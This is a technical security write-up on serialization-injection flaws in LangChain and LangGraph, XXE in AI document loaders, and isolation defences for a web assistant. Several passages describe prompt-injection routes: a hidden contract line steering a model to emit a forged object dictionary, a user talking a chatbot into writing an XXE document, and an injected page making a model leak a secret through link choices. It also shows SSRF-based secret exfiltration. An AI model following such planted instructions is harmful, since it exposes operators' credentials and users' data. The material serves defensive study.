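AI frameworks often save and reload objects. An agent might pause for a manager's approval and resume days later on a different machine, where it needs its messages, tool results and settings. Plain JSON would load these as dictionaries, so framework developers add markers that record which objects to rebuild.

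### The "lc" marker in LangChain

LangChain saves objects with the functions dumps() and dumpd() and rebuilds them with loads() and load(). It marks each saved object with the key "lc". A saved message from a model looks roughly like this:

```
{"lc": 1,
 "type": "constructor",
 "id": ["langchain_core", "messages", "ai", "AIMessage"],
 "kwargs": {"content": "Hello"}}
```

The "id" gives the path to the class, and "kwargs" gives the values for building the object. A marker of the type "secret" stands for an API key or password. It contains only the name of an environment variable, and the loader looks up the value, so developers can save an object without saving its API key.

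An ordinary dictionary can contain the same keys, because a user, a web page or a model can supply any JSON. LangChain's dumps() and dumpd() should have altered such a dictionary so that the loader could distinguish it from a real object, but they saved it unchanged. Suppose the web assistant accepts a form with a free-form "note" field, and a customer puts the dictionary above in it:

```
received:  {"note": {"lc": 1, "type": "constructor", ...}}
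saved:     {"note": {"lc": 1, "type": "constructor", ...}}
loaded:    {"note": AIMessage(content="Hello")}
```

The customer sent plain data, and the application got back a message that its own model appears to have written. This example is harmless, but the customer could have named a different class.

Yarden Porat, then at the security company Cyata, reported the flaw on 4 December 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives it a CVSS score of 9.3. According to Cyata (2025), it had gone unnoticed for two and a half years. The mistake was a missing step in the code that saves data, although Porat had been examining the loader, where a reviewer would naturally look for a deserialization flaw.

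### From a model's answer to an object

LangChain's advisory, which Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* reproduces, identifies fields in a model's response as the most common route of attack. In the web assistant, this could happen as follows:

1. The hidden line in the supplier's contract tells the model to include a dictionary with an "lc" key in its answer.
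2. The application turns the answer into a message object. The dictionary ends up in additional_kwargs or response_metadata, two fields for extra data about the response.
3. LangChain serializes the message to stream it, log it or save it in the session history.
4. A later step loads the message, finds the "lc" key and builds the object that the supplier described.

The second step is probably the hardest for an attacker. If the model writes the dictionary as part of its text, JSON stores it as a string, which the loader doesn't treat as a marker. Some code must first parse the model's answer into a dictionary, as applications often do with tool calls. The advisory's example code puts the dictionary into the data by hand, and Cyata chose not to publish a ready-made exploit. Neither source shows how often a real model would produce a suitable dictionary.

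If the application saves metadata that users send directly, as in the form example, an attacker can supply the dictionary without using the model.

An application could be vulnerable even if its developer never called load(). Cyata counts 12 affected uses of LangChain, including an older version of its event streaming, its message history and some of its caches. In these three, the application loads data that LangChain saved, so the developer has little reason to distrust it.

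### What an attacker could gain

The advisory describes two kinds of harm. An attacker could read environment variables, because the loader replaced a "secret" marker with the variable's value by default. An attacker could also create an object of any serializable class in a list of trusted packages and choose the values passed to it. Creating the object runs the class's setup code, which may open a file or send a network request.

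To steal a secret, the attacker also needs a way to receive it. If the application puts the loaded message history into the next prompt, a user may be able to ask the model to repeat the secret. Cyata describes a way that works even if the attacker never sees the model's answer. As soon as the loader created an object from a class for Amazon's Bedrock models, the object sent a request to an address in the saved data. One of the request's headers could contain the value of any environment variable. This is SSRF through deserialization, so egress control on the main application could block it.

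The sources differ on which packages LangChain trusted. The advisory lists three general ones, while Cyata also lists packages for particular companies' models, such as langchain_aws. Cyata's account is probably more complete, because its example depends on a class from langchain_aws.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* goes further and states that remote attackers can achieve arbitrary code execution. The published evidence for this is weaker. LangChain's list of permitted classes included PromptTemplate, which can hold a template written in Jinja2, a language for filling values into text. Jinja2 templates can run Python code when a program renders them, or fills in their values. Cyata found no way to make loads() render a template, so the application would have to render it after loading.

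How likely a malicious template is to run code depends on what the application expected to load. An application that loads a prompt from a shared library will normally render it soon afterwards, so a malicious template there could well run code. The application has no obvious reason to render a template that turns up in a message's metadata.

Red Hat's severity score also doesn't match its description. The score of 9.3 is based on a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on data integrity and none on availability. An attacker who could run any code could change data and stop the service, so these ratings describe the theft of secrets. NVD gives the same three impact ratings but a score of 8.2, because it assumes the harm stays within the vulnerable component.

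Cyata cites about 98 million LangChain downloads in one month to emphasise the scale of the problem. Downloads don't measure how many applications were vulnerable, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, and only applications that used one of the affected features could be vulnerable.

### Escaping, an allowlist and new defaults

LangChain's developers fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of langchain-core. The saving functions now put any plain dictionary that contains an "lc" key inside another dictionary:

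```
received:  {"note": {"lc": 1, "type": "constructor", ...}}
saved:     {"note": {"__lc_escaped__": {"lc": 1, "type": "constructor", ...}}}
loaded:    {"note": {"lc": 1, "type": "constructor", ...}}
```

The loader removes the wrapper and returns the contents as plain data. If a user's data already contained the key "__lc_escaped__", the loader would remove a wrapper that LangChain had not added. To prevent this, the code reproduced by the code-analysis service Supermodel also escapes a dictionary whose only key is "__lc_escaped__".

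Escaping fixes the original mistake. The developers also changed the loader, so that a marker that gets through can do less:

| Loader setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted classes | Any serializable class in the trusted packages | By default, only listed classes from langchain_core |
| Secrets from environment variables | On | Off |
| Jinja2 templates | Permitted | Blocked |

Upgrading doesn't rewrite records that an earlier version saved, and nothing in those records distinguishes a real object from an attacker's dictionary. A malicious record could therefore still become an object after the upgrade, but only one that the new settings permit.

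Developers can relax each setting. The new default permits only classes from langchain_core, so an application that saves objects for partner companies' models, such as ChatOpenAI, probably has to extend the list of permitted classes. According to the advisory's migration guide, however, these objects will load without changes. The easiest way to extend the list is to set allowed_objects to "all", but this also permits every other partner class on LangChain's list. LangChain recommends naming the required classes explicitly, as recorded in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373*.

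An allowlist of classes also doesn't control what a permitted class does with its values. LangChain's loader documentation, *load*, warns that the list "does not sandbox the allowed classes themselves". A saved model object includes the address of the service that runs the model, and an attacker who changes that address can redirect the application's requests. LangChain calls the resulting SSRF "expected behavior" and advises developers to treat saved objects as executable configuration. This is reasonable for configuration files that a developer wrote, but it gives little protection to an application that mixes configuration with users' data.

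### The same flaw in JavaScript

LangChain's JavaScript version uses the same marker and had the same flaw, tracked as CVE-2025-68665. Its toJSON() method did not escape plain objects with an "lc" key. JavaScript's standard JSON.stringify() function, which calls toJSON() automatically, did not escape them either. OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) gives a CVSS score of 8.6 and lists 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 as the fixed versions of the core package.

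An attacker could read environment variables if the application had turned on secretsFromEnv. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025), the attacker could also build classes from the application's import maps, which list the code available to the loader. The developers added the same escaping. The current loader also stops after 50 levels of nesting by default, so a deeply nested record can't exhaust the server.

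According to a comment in the current JavaScript code, developers should load only data they produced themselves or received from a fully trusted source. LangChain gives "your own database" as an example. This advice would not have prevented the December flaw, because the dangerous records came from the application's own database. Following it is safer now that the saving functions escape user data, provided that nobody else can write to the database and the escaping has no gaps.

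### A gap in the escaping

OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), published on 8 May, describes a gap in the Python version's escaping, tracked as CVE-2026-44843 with a CVSS score of 8.2. An attacker could exploit an error in the code that recognised LangChain's own "secret" markers to get a constructor dictionary past the escaping.

The main problem in the advisory was that some older features, including the message history and two streaming functions from the December advisory, called the loader with the setting "all". Changing the default in December did not affect them because they specified their own value.

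An attacker could use these features only if the application accepted structured input such as JSON, kept its nested dictionaries, and passed them to LangChain without checking them against a fixed format. A chat page that treats all user input as text would probably have been safe, but the form with the free-form "note" field would not have been.

The advisory's example creates an AIMessage, which does nothing harmful when the loader constructs it. LangChain's documentation describes messages and documents as safe to load for this reason. But an application may save a forged message in its history and include it in every later prompt. A forged SystemMessage could be worse, because applications use system messages for the operator's instructions, which models normally follow over anything in a document. Restricting the loader to langchain_core doesn't block forged messages, since the message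 classes are in that package.

LangChain's developers fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3. They also decided to deprecate the affected features and require developers to specify which objects to load.

### LangGraph's checkpoints

LangGraph, made by the same developers, runs agents that keep their state between steps. Its checkpointer saves the state to a database after each step so an agent can resume after a crash or a long wait. Loading a checkpoint turns the saved data back into Python objects.

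LangGraph normally saved checkpoints as msgpack, but used JSON when text contained an invalid Unicode character that msgpack couldn't encode. The JSON version had its own marker, with "lc" set to 2, and Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-64439* shows that this marker could name any Python function, not only a LangChain class. An attacker who got both the character and a suitable dictionary into the agent's state could run code when the agent next loaded the checkpoint. The attacker didn't need access to the database because the application saved the dictionary.

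The developers fixed this in version 3.0.0 of the checkpoint library by adding an allowlist and no longer saving checkpoints as JSON. OSV's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) gives the LangGraph flaw a CVSS score of 7.4, well below the 9.3 for LangChain's flaw, even though the LangGraph flaw let an attacker run any code. The LangGraph score is lower partly because it assumes that the attacker has an account and that some special conditions are met. The two scores also use different versions of CVSS.

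Msgpack checkpoints had a similar problem, CVE-2026-28277. Developers can extend msgpack to hold other types of data, and one of LangGraph's extensions contained the name of a module, the name of an object in that module, and a value. The loader imported the module and called the object, much as pickle does.

GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) lists LangGraph 1.0.10 as the fixed version, but upgrading alone doesn't block the attack. The loader's behaviour depends on a setting called allowed_msgpack_modules:

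| Setting | Types the loader rebuilds |
|---|---|
| True (the default) | All types, with a warning in the log for unregistered ones |
| None (strict mode) | A built-in set of safe types, such as dates and decimal numbers |
| A list of classes | The built-in set and the listed classes |

Operators can turn on strict mode with the environment variable LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK. LangGraph then uses the agent's state schemas to work out which classes the agent needs, so developers often don't have to write the list themselves. This works only with checkpointers that accept such a list. With others, LangGraph may log a warning and load the data without enforcing the list.

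The default accommodates the many applications that save their own classes. In the feature request *Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json*, a developer at the automation company UiPath explains that supplying a list of allowed classes makes every unlisted class come back as a plain dictionary, so UiPath couldn't register its own classes without affecting its customers' classes. In *How to register type in langgraph*, sog posted a warning message that a future version will block unregistered types. The poster had tried to register a class through an environment variable that LangGraph doesn't read.

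### Who has to be able to write the saved state

The advisory for CVE-2026-28277 describes an attacker who can already write to the checkpoint database. The flaw matters because it lets such an attacker turn database access into control of the application, including its credentials. According to the advisory, the developers knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing installations. The CVSS score of 6.8 in GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) is likewise based on an attacker with high privileges on the same or a neighbouring network.

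An attacker could sometimes manage without write access. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, combined the msgpack flaw with an SQL injection flaw in LangGraph's checkpointer for SQLite, a small database that runs inside an application:

1. An application lets users search an agent's past states and choose which fields to filter by.
2. The checkpointer puts the name of the chosen field directly into a database query.
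3. The attacker sends a crafted name that adds an invented row to the query's results.
4. LangGraph treats the row as a saved checkpoint and deserializes it.

The database never contains the malicious checkpoint, so restricting write access doesn't help. An attacker only has to control what the database returns.

Porat reported both flaws on 19 November 2025, and the developers fixed the SQL injection on 10 December, three months before they published the msgpack advisory. Their statement about existing installations was therefore reasonable only for those who had updated the SQLite checkpointer. The attack also required an application that let users choose the filter. Porat found that LangChain's hosted service, which uses a different database, was not vulnerable.

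MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA that listed no exploitation as of 6 March 2026.

Porat's report also states that LangGraph's JSON loader does not lead to code execution. A month later, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) described how it could if an attacker modified a saved checkpoint. The developers restricted the JSON loader in version 4.1.1 of the checkpoint library, so some checkpoints from before October 2025 now load as plain dictionaries.

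Caches can have the same weakness. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27794* (2026) describes a LangGraph flaw that let an attacker run code by controlling cache entries. Developers may protect a cache less carefully than a database because they expect to lose its contents, but the application deserializes both.

The table compares what an attacker needed for the main flaws.

| Flaw | What the attacker had to control | What the loader could build or call |
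|---|---|---|
| LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | Data that the application saved, including parts of a model's answer | Classes from trusted packages; environment secrets |
| LangChain, CVE-2026-44843 | Structured input that the application kept | Classes on LangChain's full list |
| LangGraph, CVE-2025-64439 | Data that the application saved in a checkpoint | Any Python function |
| LangGraph, CVE-2026-28277 | The checkpoint database, or the results of a query to it | Any Python function |

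### Schemas and type registries

All these loaders searched the data for markers and built whatever the markers described. A schema makes this unnecessary because it states in advance which fields a record has and what each may contain. If the schema for a session has a list of messages and a text note, the program builds messages from the list and leaves the note as text, whatever keys a user puts in it.

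A schema protects only the fields it describes. Developers often include a field that accepts any dictionary, such as additional_kwargs, because they can't predict what a model provider will return. Such a field is safe to keep if the program never looks for markers inside it.

Some records have to state their own type. An agent's history may contain several kinds of event, for example. The program can then use a type registry, a fixed table in its code that connects short names to the functions that build each type:

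```
builders = {"message":     build_message,
            "tool_result": build_tool_result}

load_event(record):
  if record.kind is not in builders:            refuse
  if record.fields do not match that kind:      refuse
  return builders[record.kind](record.fields)
```

The record can specify either of two functions that the developer wrote for this purpose, but not a module or a class. These functions should only store values. If either opens a file, contacts a server or looks up a secret, an attacker who can write the record can trigger that action with their own values.

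Registries take work to maintain. If a developer renames a class or adds a field, old records may no longer load, and an agent that has waited months for an approval may fail when it resumes. Developers can put a version number in each record and write code that converts old versions. They may also have to pass the registry through third-party software. MongoDB's *Upgrade API used for serialization to allow input of allowed_json_modules* records that its LangGraph checkpointer did not at first let developers supply an allowlist.

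### Signed state

The application can also sign its saved state with the same kind of secret-key tag that TensorRT-LLM adds to its messages. An attacker who can write to the database then can't forge a record without the key. Signing would have stopped Porat's invented row, as long as the loader refused records without a tag. If the loader accepts unsigned records so that old sessions keep working, the attacker can leave the tag out.

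The tag should cover the session's identifier as well as the record's contents. Otherwise, an attacker with access to the database could copy another customer's signed session into their own account, and the tag would still be valid. To stop the attacker from restoring an older version of the same session, the application also has to include a version number in the tag's calculation and keep the latest number somewhere the attacker can't change it.

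LangGraph can encrypt checkpoints, according to LangChain's documentation. Encryption hides the contents from someone who steals the database, but it reliably detects changes only if the method includes an integrity check.

A signature wouldn't have prevented LangChain's December flaw or the first LangGraph flaw. In both, the application itself saved the attacker's dictionary, so it would have signed it too. In the web assistant, the supplier's hidden line would affect the model's answer, the application would sign the session containing that answer, and the signature check would succeed when the user returned. A valid signature shows only that the application wrote the record, so the application still has to escape the data or use a schema when it saves and loads the record.

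Even a signed record that fits its schema can contain harmful text. If the supplier's contract leads the model to write that the company has already accepted the new price, the application will save that sentence as an ordinary message. Next week the loader will correctly return it as text, and the model will read it as part of the conversation.

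## XML external entities in document loaders and in XML written by models

An AI service can run several XML parsers even if its developer wrote no XML, because much of the XML it receives is inside other types of file.

| Where the XML is | What it contains | What parses it |
|---|---|---|
| Evernote export | A user's notes, all in one XML file | A loader that imports notes |
| Word-processor, spreadsheet or presentation file | Text, styles and comments, in a compressed bundle | A document converter |
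| PDF with a fillable form | Sometimes a form in XFA, an XML format from Adobe | A PDF text extractor |
| SVG image | Instructions for drawing the picture | A program that converts it to pixels |
| Request to an older business system | The fields of an order or a user account | The older system |
| Tagged answer from a model | Text between labels such as `<answer>` and `<source>` | An output parser in the application |

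A language model writes XML-tagged answers and may also write XML requests to older systems. The rest of the XML comes from whoever made the uploaded file. Restricting uploads to certain file types helps only a little, because a PDF with a malicious form still passes a file-type check that allows PDFs.

### From an uploaded file to the model's answer

Many assistants keep uploaded documents in a search index and give the model only the passages that match a question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the web assistant worked this way and had an unsafe parser, an XXE attack could proceed as follows:

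1. The attacker uploads a document with an external entity that points to a settings file on the server. They put the entity next to an unusual phrase, such as "blue heron tariff".
2. The parser opens the settings file and inserts its text where the entity stood.
3. The application divides the extracted text into passages and stores them in the index.
4. The attacker asks the assistant about the blue heron tariff. The application finds the matching passage and adds it to the prompt.
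5. The model answers from the passage, which includes the contents of the settings file.

This attack needs no prompt injection because the model is only answering a question about a document. A model might refuse to repeat text that looks like a password, but many assistants also display the source passage beside the answer.

Upgrading the parser doesn't remove the stolen text from the index, so the operator also has to delete the affected passages and replace any exposed credentials. If several customers share the index, another customer's question could retrieve the stolen text.

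The parser can read only the files that its process has permission to open. The contents also have to fit into an XML document, so a binary file or one that contains a stray "<" or "&" usually causes an error. Many settings files and private keys have neither problem.

### Evernote exports in LangChain

LangChain's EverNoteLoader turns exported notes into documents for a model. It parsed them with the iterparse() function from lxml, a Python library for XML. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-6984* (2025), the loader didn't disable external entities, so a crafted file could expose local files. Version 0.3.27 of the langchain-community package fixed the flaw.

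NVD's *CVE-2025-6984 Detail* gives the affected version as 0.3.63, which looks later than the fixed version. LangChain has several packages with separate version numbers, and 0.3.63 presumably belongs to a package other than langchain-community. Operators should check the version of langchain-community.

The flaw's CVSS score of 7.5 is based on an attack that requires no account and no action by a user. These conditions fit a public website that accepts Evernote files. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-6984* describes the attack as a malicious export file that the loader processes. On a personal laptop, somebody would first have to import that file, and the stolen text would end up in the victim's own index, so the attacker would need another way to read it.

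Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6984* lists no mitigation that meets the company's criteria for ease of use and stability. An application that doesn't need Evernote files could refuse them.

Upgrading lxml would not have helped when GitLab published its advisory in September 2025. Version 5.0 had already turned off external entities by default (lxml, 2023), but Docker's *CVE-2026-41066* explains that this applied only to the normal XML and HTML parsers, and iterparse() kept the old default. A developer who had read about the safer default could easily have assumed that it covered EverNoteLoader too.

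### A stylesheet that can read files

HTMLSectionSplitter, another LangChain component, divides a web page at its headings so that each passage covers one topic. It used an XSLT stylesheet to do this, a set of instructions written in XML for turning one document into another. Developers could supply their own stylesheet through the xslt_path argument.

NVD's *CVE-2025-6985 Detail* describes two ways to exploit the flaw, depending on the version of lxml. In versions up to 4.9, the parser expanded external entities in the stylesheet. Versions from 5.0 on don't, but the stylesheet can still call document(), a standard XSLT function that loads another document. This method uses no entities, so a scanner that looked only for entity declarations would miss it.

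NVD's description of the harm seems too broad. It lists SSH keys among the files at risk, but document() parses files as XML, so with newer versions of lxml a plain text file would normally cause an error. NVD also warns that entities could trigger web requests in older versions. However, *It's just XML, what could probably go wrong?*, the guide to the Python security package defusedxml, says that lxml's parser blocks network access by default. The guide does confirm that lxml allowed entities to read local files.

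To exploit the flaw, an attacker must also control the location of the stylesheet, as Miggo's *CVE-2025-6985* explains. Most applications probably use LangChain's built-in stylesheet, and a malicious web page isn't enough to attack those. NVD calls the flaw exploitable in "default deployments that enable custom XSLT", but a developer has to choose to let outsiders supply a stylesheet. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6985* (2025) nevertheless lists a CVSS score of 7.5, the same as for EverNoteLoader, where uploading a file could be enough.

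LangChain's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.3.9 of the langchain-text-splitters package. Aikido, a security company, reports that the developers removed the xslt_path argument and gave the parsers safer settings. According to a comment in LangChain's tests, reproduced by Supermodel Tools, removing the argument eliminates this way of attacking the component. Developers who relied on their own stylesheets now have to transform the page before passing it to LangChain.

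### Forms inside PDFs and Apache Tika

Apache Tika extracts text from almost any kind of file, so a company can use it to process all its documents. *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025) describes a critical XXE flaw in Tika that an attacker could exploit with a crafted XFA form inside a PDF. The person who uploads the PDF may never see any XML, and a reviewer who opens it may see only a form.

An earlier record of the flaw, CVE-2025-54988, named only Tika's PDF module. That module was the entry point, but the faulty code was in the shared package tika-core, so users who upgraded the PDF module and left tika-core below version 3.2.2 were still vulnerable. The earlier record also omitted the fact that in Tika 1.x the PDF parser was in the package tika-parsers. A security scanner that relied on this record could therefore have reported a vulnerable system as safe.

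| Package | Affected versions |
|---|---|
| tika-core | 1.13 to 3.2.1 |
| tika-parser-pdf-module | 2.0.0 to 3.2.1 |
| tika-parsers | 1.13 until 2.0.0 |

None of the published accounts of the flaw names an AI product. Security Affairs' *Maximum-severity XXE vulnerability discovered in Apache Tika* lists search indexes, document pipelines for programs such as Apache Solr and Elasticsearch, and compliance tools among Tika's uses. A retrieval system needs the same first steps as an ordinary search engine, and developers often build one by adding a model to an existing index. The flaw could therefore expose a company's files through an AI assistant even if the team that added the model didn't know the index used Tika.

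Tika also comes inside other software. Red Hat's version of Apache Camel, a toolkit for connecting business systems, contained tika-core. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-66516* lists an update to the toolkit dated 11 December 2025, a week after Allison's notice.

The Tika flaw has much higher severity scores than the EverNoteLoader flaw, although both let an uploaded file make the parser read local files. SecurityWeek's *Critical Apache Tika Vulnerability Leads to XXE Injection* gives 10 out of 10, and OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) gives 9.8. OSV's score is higher than EverNoteLoader's 7.5 only because it assumes that an attacker could also change data and stop the service. Red Hat mentions requests to internal systems, data tampering and a possible gain in privileges. Tampering seems possible if an internal service changes data in response to a simple request, but reading files is the more direct danger.

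MITRE's *Apache Tika core, Apache Tika parsers, Apache Tika PDF parser module* (2025) includes a CISA assessment that reported a proof of concept but did not list active exploitation.

### Entity expansion in a model's answer

Developers often ask a model to put the parts of its answer between tags, so that a program can separate them:

```
<reply>
  <answer>The offer matches the published terms.</answer>
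  <source>contract-17</source>
</reply>
```

LangChain's XMLOutputParser turns a model's XML answer into a dictionary. It used an XML parser from Python's standard library, which led to CVE-2024-1455. An attacker could exhaust the server's resources by getting a "billion laughs" document into the parser.

According to NVD's *CVE-2024-1455*, the attack works only if the application uses XMLOutputParser and exposes it through a web service, and the attacker gets malicious XML into it. The attacker can supply the XML directly or try to manipulate a model into writing it. The XML is short enough for a model to write in a single answer, but NVD doesn't report an attempt to make a particular model do so.

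The record in GCVE (2024) calls this a type of XXE attack, but the attacker can only stop the service, not read anything. GitLab's *CVE-2024-1455* (2024) therefore classifies the flaw as entity expansion and gives it a CVSS score of 5.9. The score is based on the attack being difficult. The score for LangChain's APIChain flaw is not, even though an attacker there also had to rely on a model's output.

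Servers with recent software were probably at less risk than the description suggests, because Expat, the parser that Python's standard library uses, has had built-in protection against this kind of expansion since 2021. However, CISA's assessment listed a proof of concept for the LangChain flaw.

LangChain's developers switched to defusedxml, which refuses entity declarations. According to Miggo's *CVE-2024-1455* (2024), they had to change three methods, one that parses a complete answer and two that parse an answer while the model is still writing it. A check on the finished answer would have come too late for the two streaming methods. GitLab lists 0.1.34 as the fixed version of langchain-core and Miggo lists 0.1.35, so operators should use the later one.

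### An assistant that writes XML for an older system

Older business systems often accept only XML, for example through SOAP, a standard for exchanging XML messages between programs. A company may add a chatbot so staff can describe a request in ordinary language and the model writes the XML. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how an attacker could use such a chatbot for an XML external entity (XXE) attack.

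In their scenario, the attacker asks the chatbot to create a new user profile. Most of the request is ordinary, with a role, a department and an email address. But the attacker also claims that the older system needs a complete XML document with a particular document type declaration, and tells the model to copy the declaration exactly. The declaration defines an entity that points to a local file, and the attacker asks the model to use that entity as the new user's name. The attacker also asks for only the finished document, without comments or warnings.

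With a harmless address in place of the local file, the result could look like this:

```
<!DOCTYPE user [
  <!ENTITY importedName SYSTEM "https://example.com/name.txt">
]>
<user>
  <name>&importedName;</name>
  <role>student</role>
</user>
```

If the older system's parser resolves external entities, the file's contents become the user's name, and anyone who can view the new profile can read them. The attacker doesn't have to write the whole document or know much about its format, because the model writes the rest.

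Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report no real incident of this kind and did not test the scenario, so their work gives no estimate of how often a model would copy the declaration. The uneven refusals in TicketOracle suggest that models would differ, but a document type declaration is a normal part of XML and may look less suspicious than a request to delete a user.

The scenario also requires the older system to have an unsafe parser. That is plausible, because a company may hesitate to upgrade software that other systems depend on. The older system's developers may also have assumed that every request would come from the company's own programs.

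Besides fixing the parser, the company can stop asking the model for a whole document. The model could supply only the name, role, department and email address, and the application could build the XML with an ordinary library. If the model returned "&importedName;" as the name, the library would write it as "&amp;amp;importedName;", which a parser reads as plain text. The attacker also could not add a document type declaration. This design takes little work when the requests have a fixed set of fields, but it doesn't work well for an assistant that has to write many unfamiliar kinds of XML.

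### Settings for each parser

A parser that rejects every DTD stops both external entities and entity expansion, because both depend on declarations there.

| Parser | Safer configuration |
|---|---|
| lxml's normal parser | Turn off entity resolution, network access and DTD loading; reject any document with a DTD |
| lxml's iterparse() | Use the same settings, written out in every call |
| lxml's XSLT processor | Use a fixed stylesheet and deny access to files and the network |
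| Python's standard XML library | Replace it with defusedxml |
| Java's standard parser | Turn on the feature that rejects every DTD |
| Apache Tika | Upgrade tika-core to at least 3.2.2, along with the PDF module |

In outline, a program that uses lxml's normal parser could read an upload like this:

```
parser = etree.XMLParser(resolve_entities=False,
                         no_network=True,
                         load_dtd=False,
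                         huge_tree=False)
tree = etree.parse(upload, parser)
if tree.docinfo.doctype is not empty:   refuse
```

The program can make the last check only after parsing, so the other settings have to make the parsing itself safe.

Rejecting every DTD would block some legitimate files. Evernote exports normally begin with a document type declaration that points to Evernote's DTD, and many older SVG images also have a document type declaration. A loader for these files has to accept the declaration and leave entities unresolved. lxml's FAQ recommends searching the parsed document for entity references and rejecting it if it contains any. This check wouldn't reject valid SOAP 1.2 requests, because that version of the standard already forbids entity references.

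Turning off network access or applying the outbound rules for the document parser stops the parser from making requests to internal addresses. Neither measure stops it from reading a file on the same machine through an entity, so developers also need to turn off entity resolution.

Stylesheets need their own restrictions. lxml's *Document loading and URL resolving* demonstrates a class called XSLTAccessControl, which can block document() from reading files or network addresses. Developers should be aware of three limits:

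- The demonstration blocks only reading. Some XSLT extensions can also write files, so an application should deny writing too.
- The control applies while the stylesheet runs. In the demonstration, lxml still loaded a second stylesheet through an include instruction, because it processes includes earlier, when it prepares the stylesheet.
- A stylesheet can still use an unlimited amount of processor time.

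These gaps are a good reason not to accept stylesheets from strangers at all. LangChain's decision to remove xslt_path avoids all three.

Limits on size and time are necessary even without entities. libxml2, the parser inside lxml, has had built-in limits against XML bombs since version 2.7, and the huge_tree option turns them off for very large documents. lxml's developers warn that the limits may still be too high for some services. They also warn that compressed files can expand to perhaps a thousand times their compressed size. Word-processor files are compressed, so uploads need the same limit on expanded size as downloads.

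lxml's FAQ recommends iterparse() for compressed data because a program can check each piece and stop early. Until April 2026, however, iterparse() could read local files by default. The FAQ also recommends turning off entity resolution explicitly, so a developer who followed both pieces of advice would have been safe.

### What safer defaults fixed and what they missed

Many developers never choose parser settings, so a safer default protects applications whose authors have not thought about XXE. When lxml changed its default, it closed the entity route in HTMLSectionSplitter for anyone with version 5.0 or later, almost two years before the flaw had a CVE number. It took several more releases to extend the protection:

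| Date | lxml version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2023 | 5.0.0 | The normal XML and HTML parsers stop expanding external entities by default |
| 17 April 2026 | 6.1.0 | iterparse() and a compatibility parser get the same default |
| 2 September 2026 | 6.1.3 | The default also stops the parsing of external parameter entities |

IBM's *lxml-6.1.0 metadata and description* (2026) reproduces the April release notes, which credit Sihao Qiu with finding the gap. Upgrading to lxml 6.1.0 should make applications that called iterparse() without any entity setting, as EverNoteLoader did, safe without changes to their own code. CISA's assessment in the GCVE (2026) record listed no known exploitation as of 24 April.

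Parameter entities are abbreviations used inside a DTD, and an external one can bring in declarations from another file. The release note on PyPI (2026), the public library of Python packages, credits Tomer Fichman with discovering that lxml still parsed them under the supposedly safe setting. It doesn't describe what an attacker could do with this.

A new default protects only the people who install it. Debian's *CVE-2026-41066* lists the lxml package in bullseye, an older Debian release, as vulnerable. That package is version 4.6.3, which predates even the first change, so its normal parser expands external entities too. Developers can also restore the old behaviour by setting resolve_entities to True, and some may do so if an upgrade breaks their import.

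Changing the default for entities could not affect document(), which reads files by a different mechanism. And lxml's defaults don't affect programs in other languages, such as Tika, which is written in Java.

It is hard to say how far safer defaults have reduced XXE overall. GCVE's copy of MITRE's entry on the weakness counts 1,857 vulnerabilities, but this total covers all years and all kinds of software, and there is no comparable figure for how many there would have been under the old defaults. A developer who writes the settings explicitly into each call is protected from most of these differences between versions, including the one that affected EverNoteLoader.

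## Limiting the damage with isolation, narrow tools and few credentials

vLLM's address check needed two repairs, and lxml's safer default missed one of its own parsers. A company that runs the web assistant should therefore expect some check to fail, and can arrange the parts so that the failure doesn't expose its cloud account or other customers' files.

In the redesigned assistant, the question about the supplier's contract would go like this:

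1. The main application sends the contract to a conversion worker, a container that starts for this one file. The worker has no network connection, no passwords and no cloud role, which is the set of permissions a cloud provider attaches to a machine or container. It returns plain text and shuts down.
2. The application finds the address of the terms in the user's message and labels it link-1. The model can request link-1 but can't write an address.
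3. A separate fetch worker, which can connect only to public addresses, downloads the page.
4. The application loads last week's session as plain data.
5. The application sends the prompt to the inference server with a credential. The server rejects callers without one.
6. If the model proposes to send or change something, the application asks the user first.

### Identifiers in place of URLs

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that fetches any URL, and to leave out URL fetching altogether if the application doesn't need it. If the company deals with a known set of suppliers, the assistant needs only a tool like this:

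```
{"tool": "get_terms", "supplier": "supplier-17"}
```

The application looks up supplier-17 in its own table, checks that the user may see that supplier, and builds the address. A hidden line in the contract could still make the model request the wrong supplier's terms, but the tool has no argument that accepts an internal address. The application has to reject identifiers that aren't in the table. If it pastes the identifier into a URL without that check, it has the same problem as the tools that accept a path.

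The link-1 label works for pages that the company can't list in advance, and resembles the rule for Claude's web-fetching tool. It also prevents the model from adding stolen text to an address. But the user could be the attacker, so the fetch worker still has to check where each link leads. If the application also labels the links on a fetched page, the page's author can include 26 links, one for each letter, and use an injected instruction to make the model spell out a secret by choosing among them.

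This measure affects only SSRF through the tool itself. An image loader or an XML parser can still make its own requests.

### Workers for a single file

If the parser in the conversion worker resolves an external entity, it can read only the files in its container, which are the contract and the converter's own software. Starting a new worker for each file keeps a malicious contract out of the container that converts the next customer's contract. The same kind of worker can convert old pickle files to safetensors.

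The worker's output remains untrusted. An attacker who takes over the converter can return false text, and if the worker sends its result back as a pickle, the attacker can run code in the main application when it loads the pickle. The application should accept only plain text up to a fixed size.

The fetch worker relies on egress control if its address check fails, and OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) recommends putting remote fetching in a separate network.

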